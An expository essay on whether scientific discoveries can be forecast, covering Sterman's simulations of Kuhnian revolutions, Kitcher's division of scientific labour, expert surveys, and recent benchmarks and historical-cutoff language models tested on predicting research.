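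### Kuhn's theory as a simulation

Scientific revolutions, unlike deaths, are too rare for researchers to compare hundreds of them, so John Sterman, a specialist in computer simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned Kuhn's sequence of normal science, crisis and revolution into equations. In *The Growth of Knowledge*, Sterman (1982) wanted to know whether the causes Kuhn described could produce that sequence.

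Sterman's main assumption was that a paradigm resembles a metaphor, which works well at first and less well the further people stretch it. Puzzles therefore become harder as scientists solve more of them. If they have already solved S puzzles, the next one takes on average

2 × (1 + S/400) person-years.

The first puzzle takes about two person-years to solve. After 5,270 puzzles, the total in his main simulation, the next takes about 28. A puzzle that goes unsolved for long enough becomes an anomaly.

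The other important quantity is confidence, which runs from 0, when everyone is sure that the paradigm is false, to 1, when everyone is sure that it is true. A new paradigm starts at 0.5. Three feedback loops then increase any early success:

- Confident scientists spend more time on puzzles and less on arguing about foundations, so they solve more puzzles, which raises their confidence.
- Confident scientists take longer to accept that an unsolved puzzle is an anomaly, so they count fewer anomalies, and this also raises their confidence.
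- Confidence attracts recruits, who solve more puzzles and train more students.

All three loops reverse once puzzles become hard enough. Anomalies accumulate, confidence falls, scientists notice more anomalies, and recruits go elsewhere. In the main simulation, the paradigm takes over its field within about 70 years and has lost nine-tenths of it by year 280. Confidence begins to fall about 50 years before membership does. If real fields behave like this, asking scientists what they believe would give earlier warning of a revolution than counting how many remain.

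When Sterman kept the difficulty of puzzles constant, normal science went on for ever, so revolutions in his model depend on the assumption that paradigms wear out. When he made scientists equally quick to recognise anomalies however confident they were, the paradigm lasted only about 130 years and solved 31 per cent as many puzzles. This fits Kuhn's claim that resistance to change is useful because it makes scientists explore a paradigm thoroughly. Doubling the strength of the paradigm extended its life by 59 per cent, but changing most of the other numbers changed the timing but not the pattern.

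Sterman called the numbers in his simulation highly conjectural, since nobody has measured confidence or counted anomalies over three centuries. He showed that Kuhn's account is consistent, which readers of Kuhn's book could not easily check themselves, but he did not show that it is true.

### Rival paradigms and the luck of timing

Jason Wittenberg, a political scientist, criticised the first model for leaving out competition between paradigms, and he and Sterman then added it. In Sterman and Wittenberg's *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1999), new paradigms appear at random, but are more likely to do so when scientists are working on anomalies. An observer inside the simulation could tell when a new paradigm was becoming likely but could not predict its content, because the model gives paradigms none.

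They gave detailed results in an earlier version, *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1993). They ran the model 57 times for 2,000 simulated years and analysed 1,026 paradigms, of which 350 came to dominate their field. The strength of a paradigm, meaning how many puzzles it could solve before they became hard, had no statistically significant effect on whether it came to dominate. The scientists' confidence in the old paradigm and the number of other newcomers mattered far more. Their fitted equation gives these chances of dominance for a new paradigm of average strength:

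| Confidence in the old paradigm | No other newcomers | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 65% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 9% | under 1% |

Raising a paradigm's strength from the average to the maximum would increase the 65 per cent in the middle row only to 71 per cent. In one simulation, two paradigms appeared four years apart during the same crisis. The later one was 13 per cent stronger, but the earlier one had solved a few more puzzles by the time scientists were choosing between them. The feedback loops amplified this small lead until the earlier paradigm won completely.

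Strength did affect how long a successful paradigm lasted. Paradigms that appeared during a deep crisis often won quickly and then collapsed, because too many scientists joined before anyone had worked out the foundations. Those that appeared while most scientists were still fairly content grew slowly and were more likely to reach their potential.

If real science worked like these simulations, a forecaster could predict fairly well which new paradigm would win without judging whether any of them was true. Using only a paradigm's strength and the conditions at its birth, the equation correctly predicted success or failure in about 83 per cent of cases, whereas always predicting failure would have been right in about 66 per cent. But Sterman and Wittenberg tested the equation on the same simulations they had fitted it to, and nobody can reliably measure a real community's confidence.

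The small effect of quality is also largely due to how the contest between paradigms is set up. Every new paradigm starts with five supporters, almost no solved puzzles and no anomalies. A better one differs only in that its puzzles become hard more slowly, which scientists can hardly notice until they have solved many of them. Kuhn expected a new paradigm to solve a problem that had defeated the old one, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit, but no paradigm in the model starts with such a success. Quality would probably matter more in a version where better paradigms started by solving some of the old one's anomalies.

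Wittenberg had argued that a model of a theory needs a different kind of test from a model of a real system, as Barlas (1992) explains in *Comments on "On the very idea of a system dynamics model of Kuhnian science"*. It is reasonable to test a model of Kuhn's theory by whether it resembles Kuhn's description, but the resemblance is little evidence of how often real paradigms won because of lucky timing.

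### How many scientists should try something new

In Sterman's simulations, scientists move toward the paradigms that inspire the most confidence, so they tend to crowd into one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a community ought to divide its members between approaches, and whether the members would divide themselves that way. His answer depends on each additional person on a problem usually adding less than the one before.

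Suppose, as an invented example, that ten scientists can work on an established approach or a new one. With n scientists, the established approach has a 0.8 × n/(n + 2) chance of solving the problem, and the new one has a 0.4 × n/(n + 2) chance. If all ten work on the established approach, the chance of a solution is 67 per cent. If three move to the new one, the established approach has a 62 per cent chance and the new one 24 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 71 per cent, provided they succeed or fail independently. So the community should put some people on the approach that is less likely to work.

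If every scientist joined the approach more likely to succeed, all ten would choose the established one. Suppose instead that they want credit, and that those who solve the problem share it equally. Each of the ten can then expect 6.7 per cent of the credit, while anyone who moves alone to the new approach has a 13 per cent chance of getting all of it. Others gain by following until two or three have moved, which is almost exactly the best division. Kitcher concluded that ambition can serve the community better than a pure desire to back the right theory.

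This is an attractive explanation of why scientists keep working on unpromising alternatives. It suggests that a forecaster could treat the number working on each approach as a rough sign of its chances, if scientists know those chances and respond to them, as Kitcher assumed. But in the fields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, many outsiders stayed away until the leader died, although the death had presumably not made the problems easier. The number of people working on an approach therefore depends partly on who leads the field.

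## Attempts to forecast discoveries

Sterman and Wittenberg could check their equation only against simulated science. Testing foresight in real science requires a forecast and a rule for deciding whether it came true, both fixed before anyone knows the outcome. It also requires a baseline, the score a forecaster could get without any insight. Someone who always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's will often be right, so a meteorologist has to do better than that to show skill.

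### Asking people

Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The organisers draw up a list of developments, and the experts estimate when each will happen. The experts then see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method. Years later, researchers judge whether each development has happened fully, partly or not at all.

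When a survey asks experts to date future developments, its success rate depends heavily on the scoring. A development that arrives ten years late is a success if the only question is whether it would happen, and a "partly" category lets assessors score generously. The organisers also list developments that people can already describe, many of which engineers are already working on, so the experts are dating known ideas and never have to describe a framework that nobody has conceived.

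Forecasts about AI are quicker to check, because many of them give the score that programs will reach on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) by a certain date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI researchers came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

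Todd says he was wrong too. In March 2025 he estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and progress was faster than he had projected.

At least one forecast was wrong in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a development they had placed a year away would take about eighteen months. The 65 per cent is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent on the same data. Their result is compatible with Todd's because their scenario was much bolder than most of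 the forecasts Todd scored.

Todd's error supports Popper's warning that a trend may not last when conditions change, although in this case the trend sped up. A benchmark score measures what programs can do, so forecasting one means predicting when an advance of a known kind will happen. Forecasting a discovery usually also means predicting something about its content.

### Predicting which papers will come together

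Another approach is to train programs on published papers and test them on later ones. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collects 98,000 AI papers posted online between October 2023 and September 2025, along with earlier work by the same researchers and the papers they had drawn on most. Programs could learn from the first year and had to make predictions about the second.

In one task, a program had to rank all earlier papers by how often later authors would draw on them together with a new paper. If authors went on to combine the new paper with twenty earlier ones, the score was the share of the program's top twenty choices that were among those twenty. Ranking the earlier papers by citation count scored 0.01, and choosing papers similar to the new paper's own references scored 0.16. An AI agent that had 12 hours to design and test its own ranking methods did best, with 0.19.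 That is far better than chance with hundreds of thousands of candidates, but about four in five of the agent's top choices were still wrong.

Ajith and colleagues also sorted the papers into 202 topics and tried to predict how the share of papers on each pair of topics would change from one year to the next. The best simple method was to extend each pair's recent trend in a straight line. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the real changes and accounted for 19 per cent of the variation among 4,334 pairs. For single topics, a method that counted citations to recent papers reached a correlation of 0.61, so someone could use it to guess which topics were rising. But it misjudged the size of the changes so badly that predicting the average real change for every topic would have been more accurate.

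The most ambitious task was to write the title and abstract of a future paper from the earlier papers that had influenced it most. A language model compared each attempt with the real abstract on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Text compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same broad category | 1.27 |
| One of the influential earlier papers, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
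| GPT-5's attempt | 5.64 |
| Attempt by a GPT-5 agent that could search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

The second row is the fairest baseline, since copying takes no foresight. The agent got about a quarter of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

Some attempts came much closer. In one, the agent received six papers, some on how language models handle unanswerable questions and some on how they represent truth internally. It proposed that a model's internal state contains a direction marking a question as unanswerable, which researchers could use to make the model decline to answer. This was the central idea of the real paper, and the attempt scored 9. Working from earlier papers in this way is close to how Kuhn thought researchers use exemplars.

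But the agent had the main influences on a paper that nobody had yet written, information that no forecaster has. When programs had to guess those influences from the authors' names and publication histories, only about 6 or 7 per cent of their top choices were right.

### A simulated year of research

Ajith and colleagues then combined their programs to simulate a whole year of AI research, starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024. For each simulated day, the software sampled the number of papers and the size of each team, chose the authors and the earlier work they would build on, and had GPT-5 write the titles and abstracts. It then added these papers to the literature so that later papers could build on them. The researchers ran the simulation six times.

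The simulated papers from any given month were more alike than real papers from the same month. They also became less novel over the year when the researchers compared them with everything available by then, including earlier simulated papers. This decline largely disappeared when the comparison included only real work from before October 2024. The simulated papers stayed about as different from that older literature but became more like each other.

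The uniformity of the simulated papers came mainly from their abstracts. One model wrote all of them, whereas real papers come from thousands of people with different training, equipment and ambitions. The choice of authors and references was not the cause, because both were more varied in the simulation than in reality. Kitcher's argument for dividing scientists between approaches suggests that a real field would suffer from such uniformity. A forecast can therefore be reasonable for each paper and still give a poor picture of a field.

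### Four questions about each advance

Ajith and colleagues' data cover only AI. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present CUSP, a collection of 4,760 advances in eight disciplines, all made public between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science advances come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances from widely read papers and benchmark records.

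They turned each advance into up to four kinds of question. One advance, published in December 2025, concerned the receptor in the body that opioid painkillers act on. Researchers found compounds that mainly make the receptor release a molecule called GTP, rather than bind it. In mice, one of these compounds strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without making fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart worse. The questions, with the answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave, were:

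1. Will it happen? Asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 answered no. It answered yes to an altered version in which the compounds did not improve pain relief. Both answers were wrong.
2. Which approach will work? GPT-5.4 had four options and chose compounds that weaken the receptor's signal instead of those that favour GTP release.
3. How could someone solve the problem? GPT-5.4 proposed modelling the receptor's behaviour over time and using the model to design drugs. Another language model scored such proposals out of 10.
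4. When will it happen? GPT-5.4 answered November 2029, almost four years too late.

Wu and colleagues tested six models. The table covers only advances that became public after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Will it happen? | Right approach out of four | Own proposal (out of 10) | Median error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
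| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4 months late |
| Random guessing | | 50% | 25% | | |

The models were much better at recognising the scientists' approach than at proposing it themselves. GPT-5.4's own proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what the scientists had done, although the graders gave proposals higher scores for feasibility. Most problems have several plausible solutions, and a forecaster who chooses from four options already has most of the answer.

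The yes-or-no scores look worst. Wu and colleagues point out that always answering no would have been right 57 per cent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because they corrected the models' scores for any general tendency to answer yes or no. With the same correction, always answering no should score only about 50 per cent.

More seriously, the yes-or-no questions may not measure foresight at all. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50 per cent on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, some of which may have been in its training data, so its similar score on later advances doesn't show that the difficulty lies in predicting the future. The wrong statements are altered versions of real findings, so the model often has to tell two very similar claims apart. It is also hard to be sure that an altered claim is false, since another team may have shown something close to it.

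### Why the dates came out late

All six models dated the advances too late, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards expecting slow progress. But much of the error could come from how the researchers chose the advances, all of which had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's knowledge ended in August 2025, so its dates for the advances in the table could be at most about seven months too early but any number of years too late.

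Checking forecasts only against discoveries that have already happened can make a reasonable forecaster look too pessimistic. If she expects a hundred possible discoveries at various times over the next decade, the few that arrive within the first year will mostly be ones that came sooner than she expected, even if her forecasts for the whole hundred are right on average. Similarly, physicists observed a set of Nobel discoveries a median of 38 years after predicting them, but that figure leaves out predictions that have not yet been confirmed.

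The same problem affects a baseline that beat every model by always answering with the average date of the advances, which nobody could have known beforehand. Wu and colleagues found that this baseline scored 0.857 on GPT-5.4's set, where 1 is perfect, while GPT-5.4 itself scored 0.270.

To avoid such problems, they also wrote questions whose answers lay in the future. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6 per cent, and they asked the models when it would reach 83 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 per cent the next month, earlier than every model had predicted. This is only one question, and questions that resolve early are the first that can be checked, but the result agrees with Todd's finding about human forecasters.

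### How people compare, and newer models

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 AI advances. The people answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and 67 per cent of the questions about the approach, against 40 per cent. If people can do this well, GPT-4o must have missed something in the information available beforehand. However, the people answered after the advances had been made. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but they may have half-remembered some results without recognising them.

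GPT-4o was also the weakest choice of opponent, as its knowledge ended in October 2023. GPT-5.4, the newest of the six, is no longer a leading model either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. CUSP's scores are therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do. But doing well on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee doing well on discoveries, because the possible answers to ordinary questions, such as the candidates in an election, are usually known in advance.

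Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Research funders need similar forecasts to know how much more likely a discovery becomes if they pay for a project. Popper accepted conditional predictions, and the difficulty here is practical.

### Predicting results and comparing ideas

A laboratory might need only to predict how its next experiment will turn out, which is a narrower skill. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues tested models on 405 such questions from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. The models got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and human experts got about 20 per cent.

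Unlike the models, the experts could tell which questions they were able to answer. Their predictions were correct about 5 per cent of the time when they thought an outcome could not be predicted without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time when they thought it highly predictable. The models were correct about 20 per cent of the time however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore skip the experiments whose outcomes the experts were sure about, but it could not tell which of the models' predictions to trust.

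Programs do better when they only have to choose between two ideas. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* describes a test with 11,488 pairs of ideas for improving AI programs. The task was to predict which idea in each pair would score higher on a benchmark, before anyone ran an experiment. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5 was right 61.1 per cent of the time, and much smaller models trained on earlier pairs were right 77.1 per cent of the time. Past results in this field evidently contain regularities that even a program far less capable in general than GPT-5 can learn. The researchers suggest using such programs to decide which ideas to test.

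*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) introduces a harder test, IdeaForecastBench, in which programs must come up with the ideas themselves. A program reads the literature on one of 52 topics up to a certain date and proposes up to five ideas, which a language model then compares with the papers published afterwards. The test repeats this at successive dates, for 624 rounds in all. Programs that first summarised the literature did better than those that worked from it directly.

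Oddly, Qwen2.5, a small model from Alibaba, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 did worse than GPT-4.1. The researchers had the proposals assessed without reference to later papers and found that Qwen2.5's were broader, but they could not tell how much of its lead this explained. This difficulty is expected from Rescher's trade-off between detail and security, because a forecast as vague as "someone will make language models more reliable" will always match some later paper. A model may therefore rank higher by being vague unless the benchmark also scores precision.

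### Models that have read only old books

These tests don't cover a scientific revolution, because none occurred during the two or three years they span. Some researchers have therefore tried to recreate an old one by training a language model only on text from before a certain date and testing whether it can reach a discovery that scientists made later. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested ending the training data in 1911 and testing whether a model could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

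Training a new model is necessary because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern one to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned from later text. Traces remain especially when the later knowledge has only an indirect, causal connection with the question.

Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest historical model its makers know of. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They then measured how poorly it predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its prediction error rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

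This measurement is informative, but it doesn't show that a model can foresee discoveries. A model may assign a sentence a low probability because the event was unexpected or because the words are new. Levine and colleagues would like to test whether a historical model could arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer Turing described in 1936.

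The researchers' best evidence of new reasoning so far is modest. They showed historical models a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new programs. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie, one of these models, wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All the models' correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

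The most direct attempt to recreate a revolution is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla wanted the model to produce quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In one case it answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and in most cases it failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics but gave no consistent account.

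### Leaks, size and hints

Anyone who wants to learn something from these experiments has to rule out three other explanations of a success or a failure.

The first problem is that later knowledge leaks into the training data. Libraries misdate books, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to remove such documents, but talkie still gives some correct details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version named the laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. According to 张, the model sometimes answers questions from the 1950s correctly. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they accept that this leaves modern traces.

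*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which the researchers questioned their models about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show what a model has learned, while correct answers about later events reveal a leak. The test is imperfect because a modern model chose the events, so the list favours those that are still famous. Even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff might come from a modern account that was included in the data by mistake.

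The second problem is size. Historical text is scarce, and errors in machine transcription make it less useful. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human ones, or 70 per cent after some simple cleaning. In their comparison, a model of the same design trained on the modern web scored higher than talkie on standard tests, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. If a model trained on the whole web has to be very large before it can do research-level physics, then a much smaller model's failure to make a discovery from old books shows little about whether the discovery was foreseeable.

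A third problem is that prompts can contain hints. Hla's prompts included the elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed box can't tell acceleration from gravity. Einstein had that idea in 1907 and later called it his happiest thought. Giving it to a model whose knowledge ends in 1900 spares the model one of the hardest steps.

Leaks and hints can only improve a model's results, so they cast doubt on successes rather than failures. Small size can only worsen results, and it may explain why Machina Mirabilis failed despite its hints. If a larger model succeeds, leaks and hints will be the main things to check.

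### The Einstein test

Other researchers have turned the idea into a stricter procedure, which they call the Einstein test. Experts choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers of the AI system which one. They compile everything known before it and remove anything later. They describe the problems scientists faced at the time, without emphasising the facts that turned out to be crucial. If the system requests an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result. The system passes if its solution is equivalent to the historical one or better.

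This would be a much clearer test than the attempts so far, but the cutoff date matters a great deal. In mid-1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already treated gravity as curved geometry, so a collection that ended in December 1913 could include it, unlike one that ended in 1911.

The procedure also changes the problem, because when the experts choose a breakthrough, they tell the system that a solution exists and that the question is worth asking. Its designers can hardly avoid this. For Kuhn, a puzzle is a problem with an assured solution. In 1907 nobody had assured Einstein that Newton's theory of gravitation needed replacing.

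Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, which is inventing an explanation for something surprising. In his view they have mastered induction, which finds a rule in many cases, and are quickly mastering deduction, which derives consequences from premises. General relativity could not have come from induction, because there were almost no observations that Newton's theory failed to explain. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known failure of Newton's theory was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A program looking for the simplest improvement to the existing equations would have found hardly any error to reduce, and might also have explained Mercury's orbit by adding a planet.

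Zahavy grants that a modern model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might even have avoided a mistake that Einstein and Grossmann made. In 1912 and 1913 Grossmann found a quantity very close to the one in the final equations, but the two dropped it because they wrongly thought it disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. They did not return to the right approach until 1915.

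As evidence that data alone are not enough, 张 describes an experiment in which the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model learned to predict orbits, but when the researchers tried to extract a law of gravitation from it, they got a different, wrong law for each system. Newton found a single law from the same kind of data.

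The experiment tested one model, trained in one way, so its failure to find the law does not establish that language models in general are incapable of abduction. Four months after Zahavy's paper, an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, although it combined ideas already in the literature. The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction now looks too strong, at least for mathematics.

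### What Kuhn and Lakatos would have expected

None of these researchers set out to compare Kuhn with Lakatos, so the comparison here is an inference from results they collected for other reasons.

Both men were right to expect that work within a framework would be partly foreseeable. Models often recognise the right approach among several, and small programs can learn which of two ideas will work better. There is less support for Kuhn's stronger remark that scientists know nearly everything about a result in advance. The experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study correctly predicted only a fifth of the outcomes. But Kuhn could reply that they correctly predicted about four-fifths of the outcomes they judged predictable. This suggests that some results in settled research are foregone conclusions, and that the people doing the research can identify them.

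Kuhn's account also suggests that forecasting should be easiest in mature fields with firm paradigms. Wu and colleagues' results don't fit this. On average, their models chose the right approach 48 per cent of the time in chemistry and 64 per cent in neuroscience, although chemistry has far more settled theory. This is weak evidence against Kuhn, because the chemistry questions came from only 203 papers and the scores depend on how plausible the wrong options were.

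If Lakatos was right about the positive heuristic, someone who knows what a group of researchers is building on should be able to predict roughly what they will do next. Ajith and colleagues' results partly agree with this, since GPT-5's predictions were closer to the real papers than the papers' own sources were. But computer programs were poor at predicting which earlier work a team would build on, so most of the foresight came from already knowing which line of research the team had chosen.

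Both men would have expected Hla's model to fail when a discovery required a new framework. It did, but so small a model would probably have failed whoever was right. Zahavy's history of general relativity is more informative. It fits Lakatos's account better than Kuhn's, because physicists were not in a crisis over gravitation when Einstein began to replace Newton's theory.
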